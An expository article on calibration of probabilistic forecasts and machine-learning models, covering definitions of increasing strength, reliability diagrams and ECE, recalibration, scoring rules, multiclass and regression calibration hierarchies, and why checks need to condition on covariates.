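# Calibration of probabilistic classifiers and regressors: what it means, and why checks must condition on covariates as well as predictions

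## What does it mean for a forecaster to be calibrated?

In statistics and machine learning, calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. The forecaster may be a person, a hospital's risk formula or a neural network that labels images. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain for each day is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, about 10% of the days given a 10% chance, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses.

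A dry day after a 70% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, since three in ten of those days should be dry. We can only judge calibration over many cases, so the verdict depends on which cases we group together. Much of the difficulty with calibration comes from that choice.

The idea of calibration developed in weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service began adding rain probabilities to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, which let meteorologists compare thousands of stated probabilities with the weather that followed. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described results from American programmes for rain and for daily maximum and minimum temperatures, and concluded that weather forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. ("Reliability" is the meteorologists'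 word for calibration.) Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the definition that people still quote: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, the long-run proportion that occurs should be 30%.

A poorly calibrated model can lead to overtreatment even when it ranks cases well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers compared on two million British patients. The formulas were almost equally good at giving higher risks to the patients who later fell ill, but one of them, NICE Framingham, consistently overestimated the risk. Under the usual rule of treating anyone whose risk is above 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated formula, QRISK2-2011.

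### Three conditions of increasing strength

Let $Y$ be the outcome, equal to 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Let $X$ be the covariates, the information that describes a case, such as air pressure, season, and whether it rained the day before. The forecaster states a probability of rain, $f(X)$, using all or only part of that information.

A conditional expectation is an average within a group. $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average of $Y$ among all days with covariates $x$. Because $Y$ is always 0 or 1, this average is the share of those days that are wet. We call it the true conditional probability and write it $Q(x)$. $E[Y \mid f(X)]$ is the average of $Y$ among all days that received the same prediction, whatever their covariates.

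Dawid distrusted talk of a "true" probability of rain on a given day. To define one, somebody would have to pick out past days that were identical in all relevant respects, and Dawid doubted that this was practically meaningful or that two forecasters would pick the same days. The objection is fair, and $Q(x)$ avoids it only because it is the true probability relative to a stated list of covariates. Adding humidity to the list, for example, can change $Q$.

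A forecaster can now meet any of three conditions, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Average calibration: $E[f(X)] = E[Y]$. Over the whole population, the mean prediction equals the mean outcome.
2. Calibration given the prediction: $E[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X)$. Among cases that receive the same prediction, the outcomes match that prediction.
3. Calibration given the covariates: $f(X) = E[Y \mid X] = Q(X)$. The prediction equals the true conditional probability for almost every value of the covariates.

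"Calibrated" without qualification nearly always refers to the second condition, as in the rain example above. The names vary between fields. Van Calster and colleagues, writing for doctors, call the three conditions mean, moderate and strong calibration. Between mean and moderate they add weak calibration, at which risks are neither too high overall nor too extreme. Forecasting researchers and actuaries call the second condition "auto-calibration". Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use "strong calibration" differently, for a set of three long-run conditions on forecast distributions. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) explain in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that for yes-or-no outcomes, many rival definitions are equivalent to calibration given the prediction. With several classes or numerical outcomes, these definitions are no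 longer all equivalent.

Each condition implies the one before it, and the proof is only averaging. The wet share among the days with a given forecast is the average of $Q$ over those days. If $f$ equals $Q$ everywhere, that average is the forecast itself:

$$E[Y \mid f(X)] = E[Q(X) \mid f(X)] = E[f(X) \mid f(X)] = f(X).$$

So the third condition gives the second. Now average both sides of the second condition over all the forecast values, and the first drops out:

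$$E[Y] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid f(X)]\,\big] = E[f(X)].$$

### The base-rate forecaster

A forecaster can be calibrated given the prediction without being calibrated given the covariates. Suppose it rains in a town on 25% of days, with rain on 55% of days that follow a wet day and 15% of days that follow a dry day. (The numbers are consistent, since a quarter of 55% plus three quarters of 15% is 25%.) Let $X$ be the previous day's weather. A forecaster who always predicts a 25% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated given the prediction, because every day gets the same prediction and 25% of days are wet. But the forecast is wrong for both values of $X$, since it is 30 percentage points too low after a wet day and 10 points too high after a dry one.

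Dawid cited this forecaster as a reason why calibration alone does not make forecasts good. His framework includes a remedy. The checker may pick the test days by any rule that uses only what was known beforehand, and then compare the average forecast on those days with the share that turned out wet. One of Dawid's examples selects only the trials that follow an occurrence of the event, which in the town means the days after rain. The forecaster who says 25% fails the check on those days.

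A forecaster can also meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose a second forecaster in the same town does look at yesterday's weather but exaggerates its effect, saying 70% after a wet day and 10% after a dry one. The average forecast is still 25%, so average calibration holds. But only 55% of the days with a 70% forecast are wet, as are 15% of the days with a 10% forecast.

A constant forecast is an extreme case, but predictors that vary can have the same fault. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) gives a small example in which the prediction is the mean of a numerical outcome. In insurance terms, half the customers are type A and cost 2 on average, a quarter are type B and cost 6, and a quarter are type C and cost 10. Charging everyone 5 is calibrated given the prediction, and so is charging A customers 2 and everyone else 8. Under the second tariff,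 the customers who pay 8 do cost 8 on average, but the B customers among them subsidize the C customers. Several tariffs meet the second condition, but only charging 2, 6 and 10 meets the third.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

People usually check calibration given the prediction on real data by drawing a reliability diagram. They sort the cases into bins by predicted probability, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. For each bin, they plot the share of cases in which the event happened against the average prediction. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on or near the diagonal. Points below it mean that the forecasts were too high, and points above it mean that they were too low. A histogram of the predictions usually goes underneath to show how many cases each bin holds.

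The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the picture down to one number. In the exact version, for an unlimited population, it is the average distance between the prediction and the frequency that goes with it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = E\big[\,|E[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)|\,\big].$$

With a finite sample, analysts take the gap in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Here is the sum for 100 invented days and three bins:

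| Forecast range | Days | Mean forecast | Wet days | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33% | 50 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 33 to 67% | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 67 to 100% | 20 | 0.85 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.50 × 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.00 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.06. Average calibration is still perfect, because the mean forecast over all 100 days is 0.37 and 37 of the days were wet. The lowest forecasts are too low and the highest are too high, so the errors cancel exactly when they are averaged with their signs.

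Errors can cancel in the same way inside a bin. Suppose the middle bin holds 15 days with a forecast of 40%, of which 9 were wet, and 15 days with a forecast of 60%, of which 6 were wet. Each forecast is off by 20 points, but in opposite directions, so the bin's gap is zero. Treating the two forecasts separately doubles the ECE to 0.12. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns about this cancellation.

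A second problem with bins is that somebody has to choose them. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew the diagram for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three versions looked drastically different. The small sample, only 92 days, must be part of the reason, but the paper cites similar instability in large datasets. Their method sets the bins from the data, assuming that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Other researchers have stopped using bins. *V-ECE* (2026) covers several estimators that do without them, including one that smooths over neighbouring predictions, and adds a new one that gives a one-sided bound on the error.

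Machine learning took up these tools in earnest after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared two image classifiers on the same set of pictures. The older one, a small network with 5 layers, was about as accurate as it was confident. The newer one had 110 layers and made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. (With many classes, "confidence" here means the probability of the class that the network picks.)

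### Recalibration

If it rains on only 70% of the days with an 85% forecast, we can correct the forecast by reading 85% as 70%. Recalibration makes such corrections systematically. It leaves the trained model unchanged and uses held-out data to learn a function that maps the model's predictions to better ones. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve $\sigma(az + b)$, where $z$ is the model's raw score, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the held-out data. Isotonic regression restricts the shape of the function less. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the outcomes.

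Recalibration does not always help. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five recalibration methods to 21 kinds of classifier on tables of real data. They measured log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what happened. Platt scaling cut the loss by nearly 10% on average, but reduced it in only 49.8% of individual instances. Isotonic regression slightly increased the average loss. The strongest models seldom improved. Some of the harm may come from holding out cases for recalibration, which leaves fewer for training, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of recalibration itself.

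A more basic limit, for the three conditions, is that Platt scaling and isotonic regression take only the prediction as input. They give any two days with the same original forecast the same corrected forecast, however different the days are. By this standard, the forecaster who always says 25% needs no correction. Dawid similarly pointed out that when forecasters correct themselves, a good calibration curve afterwards does not guarantee that their forecasts match the observed frequencies on other selections of days.

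### Proper scoring rules and sharpness

ECE cannot serve as the only measure of a forecaster, because always stating the base rate brings it to zero. A proper scoring rule is harder to satisfy so cheaply. It assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. If no other answer does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, has this property, and so does log loss. For the Brier score the proof is one line. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected penalty is

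$$E[(p - Y)^2] = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q).$$

The second term is plain chance and no forecaster can reduce it. The first is zero only when $p = q$.

Back in the rainy town, the two measures disagree about who is better:

| Forecaster | After a wet day | After a dry day | ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the true probability | 55% | 15% | 0 | 0.158 |
| Exaggerates | 70% | 10% | 0.075 | 0.165 |
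| Always states the base rate | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.188 |

The exaggerating forecaster is the only one of the three with any calibration error, but it still beats the base-rate forecaster on the Brier score, because knowing which days are riskier improves the score more here than getting the probabilities exactly right. Statisticians can split such a score into parts that measure calibration and the ability to tell riskier days from safer ones separately. Similarly, in Manokhin and Grønhaug's experiment, one of the 21 "classifiers" simply predicted the class average. It had the best average rank of all on an index related to ECE, but on log loss it came near the bottom, just ahead of methods such as naive Bayes and nearest neighbours.

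The base-rate forecaster lacks sharpness, which Gneiting and colleagues define as the concentration of the forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, this is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not the outcomes, and is worth little by itself. The exaggerating forecaster, for example, is sharper than is justified. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, which rules out the exaggeration but still favors a forecaster who says 55% and 15% over one who always says 25%.

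### What a check on the predictions leaves out

Most checks ignore the covariates, and there is a good reason for this. Dawid argued that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts and the outcomes, so that anyone with those two columns can run the check without access to the model or the information behind it. Resin and colleagues keep to this principle and point out that calibration given the prediction is the strongest condition it allows. The principle excludes the third condition, which is also far more demanding. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopic, and Gatti considers it unattainable for any model fitted to a finite sample of noisy data.

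People who use forecasts, though, mostly have a particular case in front of them and know things about it. As *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) explains, a reliability diagram sorts cases into bins by the prediction only, and ECE averages over those bins, but someone who wants the probability for a particular kind of case needs bins in the prediction and the covariates together. For the forecaster who always says 25%, the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, yet a farmer who got rain yesterday and reads that forecast faces a 55% chance of more. How much does a check miss when it averages over the covariates, both in general and in the models people use?

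## Which definitions of calibration are used for several classes and for numerical outcomes?

A rain forecast gives one probability, but a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds gives ten for each picture, and a forecast of tomorrow's wind speed can be a whole probability distribution. Calibration given the prediction means that among cases with the same ten probabilities, or the same distribution, the outcomes match that prediction. Hardly any two cases receive exactly the same prediction, so in practice people check one feature of it, such as the largest probability, and average over the rest. This check can miss errors in other parts of the prediction, even before covariates are considered.

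### Several classes

Suppose there are $k$ classes and the model states a probability for each, $f(X) = (f_1(X), \dots, f_k(X))$. Let $c(X)$ be the class with the highest probability, which the model picks as its answer, and let $h(X)$ be that probability, the model's confidence. Four conditions are in common use:

- Auto-calibration: $P(Y = j \mid f(X)) = f_j(X)$ for every class $j$. Among cases with the same full list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as the list states.
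- Class-wise calibration: $P(Y = j \mid f_j(X)) = f_j(X)$ for every class $j$. Among pictures with a 30% probability of "cat", 30% are cats, whatever the other nine probabilities were.
- Class-wise confidence calibration, or top-label calibration: $P(Y = c(X) \mid c(X), h(X)) = h(X)$. Among pictures that the model labels "cat" with 80% confidence, 80% are cats.
- Confidence calibration: $P(Y = c(X) \mid h(X)) = h(X)$. Among all pictures that the model labels with 80% confidence, 80% of the labels are right.

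Auto-calibration is the natural extension of the rain example, but the number of possible predictions grows very fast with the number of classes. If a model states its probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no outcome, 66 for three classes, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. A direct check would need enough cases for each forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, consider the full condition infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes. Confidence calibration needs only a single reliability diagram. Most papers on neural networks measure this version, and an "ECE" reported without further explanation usually refers to it.

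Gupta and Ramdas think confidence calibration, though popular, is a poor choice. Suppose a model tells half its patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with 60% confidence. It is right for 20% of the first half and all of the second. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are right, so the model is perfectly confidence calibrated. But a patient who hears "disease 1, 60%" has only a 20% chance of having disease 1. Diagnoses are reported with the name of the disease, so the check should also condition on the name. Doing so raises the ECE from 0 to 0.4.

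Something similar happens with real classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas tested ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Among pictures labelled with 50% to 60% confidence, the average confidence was 54.5% and the accuracy was almost the same. However, the accuracy was about 20% when the network predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. These two figures are rough because few pictures fell in this range, while nearly 92% had a confidence above 90%. Among those above 90%, average confidence and accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point overall, but by about 5 points for one class that made up roughly 8% of all the test pictures.

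Across four network architectures, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the confidence ECE. With unlimited data, the top-label ECE can never be smaller than the confidence ECE, which pools the classes and so lets errors with opposite signs cancel. In a finite sample, part of the difference is probably noise, because splitting each bin by class leaves fewer images per group, and chance deviations raise any average of absolute gaps.

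### Which class-based conditions imply which

Resin and colleagues worked out the full set of implications. They include two more conditions. Marginal calibration requires the average probability of each class to equal its overall frequency. Modal calibration, which they introduced, requires the model to pick the right winner: among the cases for which it picks "cat", cats must be the most common class. The implications are:

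- Auto-calibration implies class-wise, class-wise confidence and modal calibration.
- Class-wise calibration implies marginal calibration.
- Class-wise confidence calibration implies confidence calibration.

No other implications hold, except those that follow from combining these. The proofs use the same kind of averaging as before, and Resin and colleagues give a counterexample for each implication that fails.

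One of the counterexamples is a forecast that is confidence calibrated but picks the wrong class. Suppose a forecaster says every day that the chances are 40% for sun, 30% for cloud and 30% for rain, when 40% of days are actually sunny, 50% cloudy and 10% rainy. The forecaster always picks sun with 40% confidence and is right on 40% of days, so the forecast is confidence calibrated. It is also class-wise confidence calibrated, because sun is the only class it ever picks. But cloud is the most likely weather, and the forecast chance of rain is three times too high. Neither check tests how the forecaster divided the other 60% of probability between cloud and rain.

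A class-wise confidence calibrated model can't make this mistake when its confidence is above 50%, because the class it predicts then occurs more than half the time and no other class can be more common. The risk is greatest when there are many classes and confidence is low.

Modal calibration has the opposite weakness, because a model can satisfy it even when its confidence is badly wrong. For example, a model that always gives one of two classes a probability of 100%, when that class occurs 70% of the time, correctly identifies the more likely class but is far too confident. Resin and colleagues suggest checking confidence, modal and marginal calibration together, which requires one reliability diagram, a table of predicted against actual classes, and a comparison of averages. They think this would serve the vast majority of applications, but say it has yet to be tried in practice.

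A more laborious option is to draw a separate reliability diagram for every class. Even that can miss a lot, as another of their examples shows. Six forecasts for classes A, B and C are equally common:

| Stated probabilities (A, B, C) | Actual frequencies (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 10%, 60%, 30% |
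| 20%, 40%, 40% | 20%, 60%, 20% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 30%, 10%, 60% |

All six forecasts are wrong, but the diagrams for A, B and C all lie exactly on the diagonal. For example, two of the forecasts give A a 40% chance. A occurs 60% of the time after one and 20% of the time after the other, which averages to 40%. Finding the errors requires looking at all three predicted probabilities together, but it doesn't require any covariates.

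### Numerical outcomes

When the outcome is a number, such as a temperature, a full forecast is a distribution. We can describe it by its cumulative distribution function $F$, where $F(t)$ is the stated probability that the outcome will be $t$ or less. The $\alpha$-quantile $q_\alpha$ is the value that the outcome should stay at or below with probability $\alpha$. For continuous distributions, the main conditions are:

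| Condition | Definition |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | $P(Y \le t \mid F) = F(t)$ for every $t$ |
| Threshold calibration | $P(Y \le t \mid F(t)) = F(t)$ for every $t$ |
| Quantile calibration | $P(Y \le q_\alpha \mid q_\alpha) = \alpha$ for every level $\alpha$ |
| Marginal calibration | $P(Y \le t) = E[F(t)]$ for every $t$ |
| PIT (probabilistic) calibration | $F(Y)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 |
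| Mean calibration | $E[Y \mid \mu_F] = \mu_F$, where $\mu_F$ is the mean of $F$ |

Auto-calibration again means that among cases with the same entire forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast. Threshold calibration treats the forecast as many yes-or-no forecasts, one for each temperature. For example, among the days with a stated 30% chance of 20 degrees or less, 30% should turn out that way, and likewise for every other temperature and percentage. Quantile calibration fixes the percentage and groups days by the temperature forecast for it. Among the days on which the forecaster gives 25 degrees as the 90% quantile, 90% should stay at or below 25. Marginal calibration only compares the average forecast with the overall distribution of outcomes, so shuffling the forecasts among the days would not affect it. Mean calibration, which the insurance tariffs in Gatti's example satisfied, needs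 only a predicted number, not a distribution.

The PIT, or probability integral transform, takes more explaining. For each case, look up the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the forecaster gave a 30% chance to 18 degrees or less and the temperature turned out to be exactly 18, the PIT value is 0.3. If the forecast distribution is right, 10% of the outcomes should land in its lowest tenth, 10% in the next tenth, and so on, because

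$$P(F(Y) \le p) = P(Y \le q_p) = p.$$

A histogram of the PIT values should then be flat. For discrete outcomes, such as counts, one picks the PIT value at random within the jump that $F$ makes at the outcome. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a hump in the middle of the histogram means that the forecast distributions are too wide, a U shape often means that they are too narrow, and a slope points to bias. A flat histogram guarantees that prediction intervals between two quantiles contain the outcome as often as they should, on average over all cases.

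*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) proved many of the implications between these conditions. Auto-calibration is the strongest and implies all the others in the table. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, by averaging. If the distributions are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range, and there are only countably many possible forecasts, then threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent and imply both marginal and PIT calibration. PIT and marginal calibration do not imply each other, and together they do not imply threshold calibration.

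Without those technical assumptions, parts of the hierarchy fail. Resin and colleagues give a forecast with three ordered outcomes that is quantile calibrated but neither marginally nor PIT calibrated, and another that is threshold calibrated but neither quantile nor PIT calibrated. If we number the classes A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, their six-forecast example satisfies threshold, quantile, marginal and PIT calibration, even though every forecast is wrong.

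Weaker calibration conditions tend to be used more often than stronger ones. Checking PIT or marginal calibration requires a single plot, while checking threshold or quantile calibration requires a reliability diagram for each threshold or quantile level. Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for numerical outcomes.

### Why most of the definitions agree for yes-or-no outcomes

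A forecast for a yes-or-no outcome is a single probability. The stated chance of rain determines the stated chance of a dry day, so conditioning on one class probability is the same as conditioning on the whole forecast. Auto-calibration, class-wise calibration and threshold calibration are therefore equivalent in this case. Class-wise confidence calibration is also equivalent to them, because the predicted class and its confidence determine the forecast.

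It is less obvious that PIT calibration should join them, since it pools all the forecasts into one histogram. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2013 that it does, and when there are finitely many forecast values, all strictly between 0 and 1, we can see why with a little algebra. Suppose it rains on a share $q$ of the days with a stated chance of rain $p$. Count a dry day as 0 and a wet day as 1. The PIT values of the dry days then spread evenly between 0 and $1-p$, and those of the wet days between $1-p$ and 1. The density is $(1-q)/(1-p)$ on the left part and $q/p$ on the right part, so at the point $1-p$ it jumps by

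$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The jump for each forecast value is at a different point, so the errors of different forecasts cannot cancel. The pooled histogram is flat only if every jump is zero, which means $q = p$ for every forecast.

Some definitions remain weaker. Marginal calibration reduces to average calibration, which the exaggerating forecaster in the rainy town satisfied. Confidence calibration is weaker because it pools confident forecasts of rain with equally confident forecasts of dry weather. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on half the days and 20% on the other half, when the true frequencies are 70% and 10%. Confidence is 80% every day, and so is overall accuracy, because the forecaster is right on 70% of the days forecast as wet and 90% of those forecast as dry. Modal calibration is also weaker, as is quantile calibration in the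 form that Resin and colleagues use for outcomes that can take particular values with positive probability.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

For numerical outcomes, errors in different forecasts can cancel in the PIT histogram, and Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. In each round, nature draws a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$. The outcome then comes from $N(\mu,1)$. We can think of $\mu$ as everything that a meteorologist could know about the current state of the atmosphere. Four forecasters compete over 10,000 rounds:

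- The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and states the true distribution, $N(\mu,1)$.
- The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always states $N(0,2)$, the distribution of the outcomes over all rounds. This is the base-rate forecaster from the rainy town, in a numerical version.
- The unfocused forecaster knows $\mu$ but blurs the forecast to one side, stating an equal mixture of $N(\mu,1)$ and $N(\mu+\tau,1)$. A coin toss decides whether $\tau$ is 1 or −1.
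- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example that the meteorologist Hamill published in 2001, hands each forecast to one of three students at random. One states $N(\mu+\tfrac12, 1)$, another $N(\mu-\tfrac12, 1)$, and the last gets the centre right but states too large a variance, $N(\mu, 1.69)$.

All four PIT histograms looked essentially flat. The coverage of the prediction intervals was no more help in telling them apart:

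| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

This follows from the theoretical distribution of the PIT values, which is exactly uniform for the first three forecasters. For Hamill's forecaster, the cumulative distribution is never more than 0.0032 away from the uniform one, which is far too little to see in a histogram.

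The cancellation is easiest to follow for the unfocused forecaster. Here all values are measured relative to $\mu$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$. When $\tau = 1$, the forecast is $\Phi_+(x) = \tfrac12[\Phi(x) + \Phi(x-1)]$. When $\tau = -1$, it is the same curve moved one unit to the left. So if the stated $p$-quantile is $x$ in the first case, it is $x - 1$ in the second. The outcome falls below these quantiles with probabilities $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x-1)$, whose average is $\Phi_+(x)$, which equals $p$ by the definition of $x$. The stated quantile is therefore too high when $\tau = 1$ and too low when $\tau = -1$, and because each case occurs half the time, the errors in probability cancel.

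A plot of marginal calibration reveals problems with two of the forecasters. The unfocused forecaster's average forecast over all rounds has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. The average forecast from Hamill's forecaster is also too spread out. The climatological forecaster trivially passes this check as well, because its average forecast is the overall distribution of outcomes.

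### Conditioning on the forecast catches one of them

A stronger check groups the rounds by forecast. Suppose the unfocused forecaster states a distribution with mean 1.5. There are two ways in which this can come about: either $\mu$ was 1 and the blur went up, or $\mu$ was 2 and the blur went down. The stated distribution is identical in both cases. But nature draws values of $\mu$ near 1 more often than values near 2, so the first explanation is right 82% of the time, and the average outcome after this forecast is only about 1.18. In general, when the stated mean is $m$, the average outcome is

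$$E[Y \mid m] = m - \tfrac12 + \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This is below $m$ when $m$ is positive and above it when $m$ is negative, so the forecasts are too extreme on both sides. Anyone with enough forecasts and outcomes could detect this without seeing $\mu$. Gneiting and Resin make the general point that the unfocused forecast is calibrated for its mean and quantiles on average over all cases, but not once we condition on what the forecaster stated. Hamill's forecaster fails in the same way. The student who overstates the variance is easy to identify, since nobody else states a variance of 1.69.

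Grouping by forecast reveals no problem with the climatological forecaster. All 10,000 rounds fall into one group, where the outcomes do follow $N(0,2)$. Gneiting and Resin classify this forecast as auto-calibrated, so it meets the strongest condition that Dawid's principle allows. We need the covariate $\mu$ to find anything wrong. In rounds with $\mu = 2$, the forecaster still centres the distribution on 0, and the 90% interval, from about −2.3 to 2.3, contains the outcome only about 63% of the time. In rounds with $\mu = 0$, it contains the outcome about 98% of the time.

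The unfocused and climatological forecasters both produce a flat histogram, but they fail in different ways. The unfocused forecaster misuses information, and a better check on its predictions detects this. No check on the predictions can detect the climatological forecaster's failure, which is to leave information out.

Proper scores rank the four forecasters in a different order. The logarithmic score, which is log loss for numerical outcomes, ranks the auto-calibrated climatological forecaster last, as the Brier score did with the base-rate forecaster in the rainy town. The continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over all thresholds, gives the same order as the logarithmic score. But if the climatological forecaster were the only one available, we could not tell from its score of 1.75 whether the outcomes were hard to predict or the forecaster was ignoring useful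 information.

### A common target for recalibration

Much of the work on neural networks that predict numbers takes its definition of calibration from *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018). Under this definition, a model is calibrated if, for every $p$, the outcome falls below the model's stated $p$-quantile with probability $p$, on average over all cases. For continuous forecasts, this is PIT calibration.

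Their recalibration method follows from the definition. They count how often held-out outcomes fall below each stated quantile. If only 80 of 100 fall below the stated 95% quantile, they relabel it as the 80% quantile. To do this for all levels at once, they fit an increasing function $R$ with isotonic regression and replace every forecast $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$. They tested this on eight public datasets. For a Bayesian neural network, their measure of calibration error fell on all eight, for example from 0.102 to 0.021 on a dataset about cars' fuel consumption. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two.

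These improvements are real, but they are in the same average quantity that the method adjusts. The method relabels every case in the same way, and when the PIT histogram is already flat it has nothing to change. It would leave all four simulated forecasters practically unchanged, including the climatological one. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecast equal to the overall distribution of outcomes meets their definition without using the features at all, so they also ask for sharpness.

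### Models that state a mean and a variance

Many regression models in chemistry and engineering output only a predicted value $m(X)$ and a standard deviation $u(X)$ that describes the likely size of the error, rather than a full distribution. Checking whether outcomes have a variance of 1 among cases with a stated variance of 1 is a badly posed test, because even the ideal forecaster fails it, as Gneiting and Resin note. That forecaster states a variance of 1 in every round, but the outcomes over all rounds have a variance of 2 because the centre of the distribution also varies.

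The remedy is to look at errors instead of outcomes. Divide each error by its stated size to get a z-score,

$$Z = \frac{Y - m(X)}{u(X)}.$$

If the stated sizes are right on average, the mean of $Z^2$ is about 1. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, defines two stronger conditions. Consistency is calibration given the stated uncertainty, and adaptivity is calibration given the covariates:

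$$\text{consistency: } E[Z^2 \mid u(X) = \sigma] = 1 \text{ for every } \sigma,$$
$$\text{adaptivity: } E[Z^2 \mid X = x] = 1 \text{ for every } x.$$

The usual reliability diagrams for regression check consistency by sorting cases into bins by $u$ and comparing the typical error in each bin with the stated one. Pernot considers adaptivity the main concern of people who use such models, since a chemist wants to know how far to trust the prediction for the molecule at hand. The common validation methods in chemistry and materials science do not test adaptivity.

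The simplest example of a model that is consistent but not adaptive is one that states the same uncertainty for every case. Suppose the errors have a variance of 1 for half the molecules in a dataset and 9 for the other half, and the model states a variance of 5 for all of them. The mean of $Z^2$ is 0.2 for the first half and 1.8 for the second, so it is 1 overall. The model is also consistent, because it states only one uncertainty. But it is not adaptive, because it overstates the uncertainty for the first half and understates it for the second. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows this with artificial data whose noise varies from case to case. After Pernot replaced all the correct uncertainties with one constant, the dataset still passed the test of average calibration, with a z-score variance of 1.00, but it was no longer adaptive. Pernot also found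 a lack of adaptivity in a neural network that predicts the energies of molecules.

Pernot states that neither consistency nor adaptivity implies the other, except when the covariate and the stated uncertainty always rise or fall together. That is right for a single covariate, such as a molecule's mass. Suppose the true error variance is always 1, and the model states 2 for half the molecules of every mass and 2/3 for the other half, based on an irrelevant feature. The mean of $Z^2$ is then 0.5 in one half and 1.5 in the other. It averages to 1 at every mass, so the model is adaptive with respect to mass but not consistent. But if $X$ stands for all the covariates that the model uses, $u(X)$ is a function of $X$, and adaptivity implies consistency by averaging over $X$. Consistency still does not imply adaptivity, and this is the failure that matters most in practice.

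Both conditions use $Z^2$, which ignores the sign of the error, so a model whose predictions are always exactly 1 too low, with a stated uncertainty of 1, satisfies both. Pernot therefore recommends checking separately that the average z-score is near zero. Consistency is also weaker than calibration given the whole prediction, because it conditions only on the stated uncertainty and not on the predicted value. A model could satisfy consistency while understating its errors for high predictions and overstating them for low ones.

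### Names with more than one meaning

Resin and colleagues complain of a "perplexing variety of names" for the class-based conditions, and the rest of the field is not much tidier. These are the terms most likely to cause confusion:

- "Marginal calibration" usually means that the average forecast distribution matches the overall distribution of outcomes, as in Gneiting and colleagues. Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, writing in 2023, use it for class-wise calibration. Pernot calls a model calibrated "marginally" if its prediction intervals have the right coverage on average.
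- "Strong calibration" is calibration given the covariates for Van Calster and colleagues. The three long-run conditions that Gneiting and colleagues group under the same name are PIT calibration, marginal calibration and one called exceedance calibration. The climatological forecaster fails it under both definitions.
- "Top-label calibration" means class-wise confidence calibration in Gupta and Ramdas, who condition on the picked class. Several other papers, including the one by Marx and colleagues, use the term for ordinary confidence calibration, which does not.
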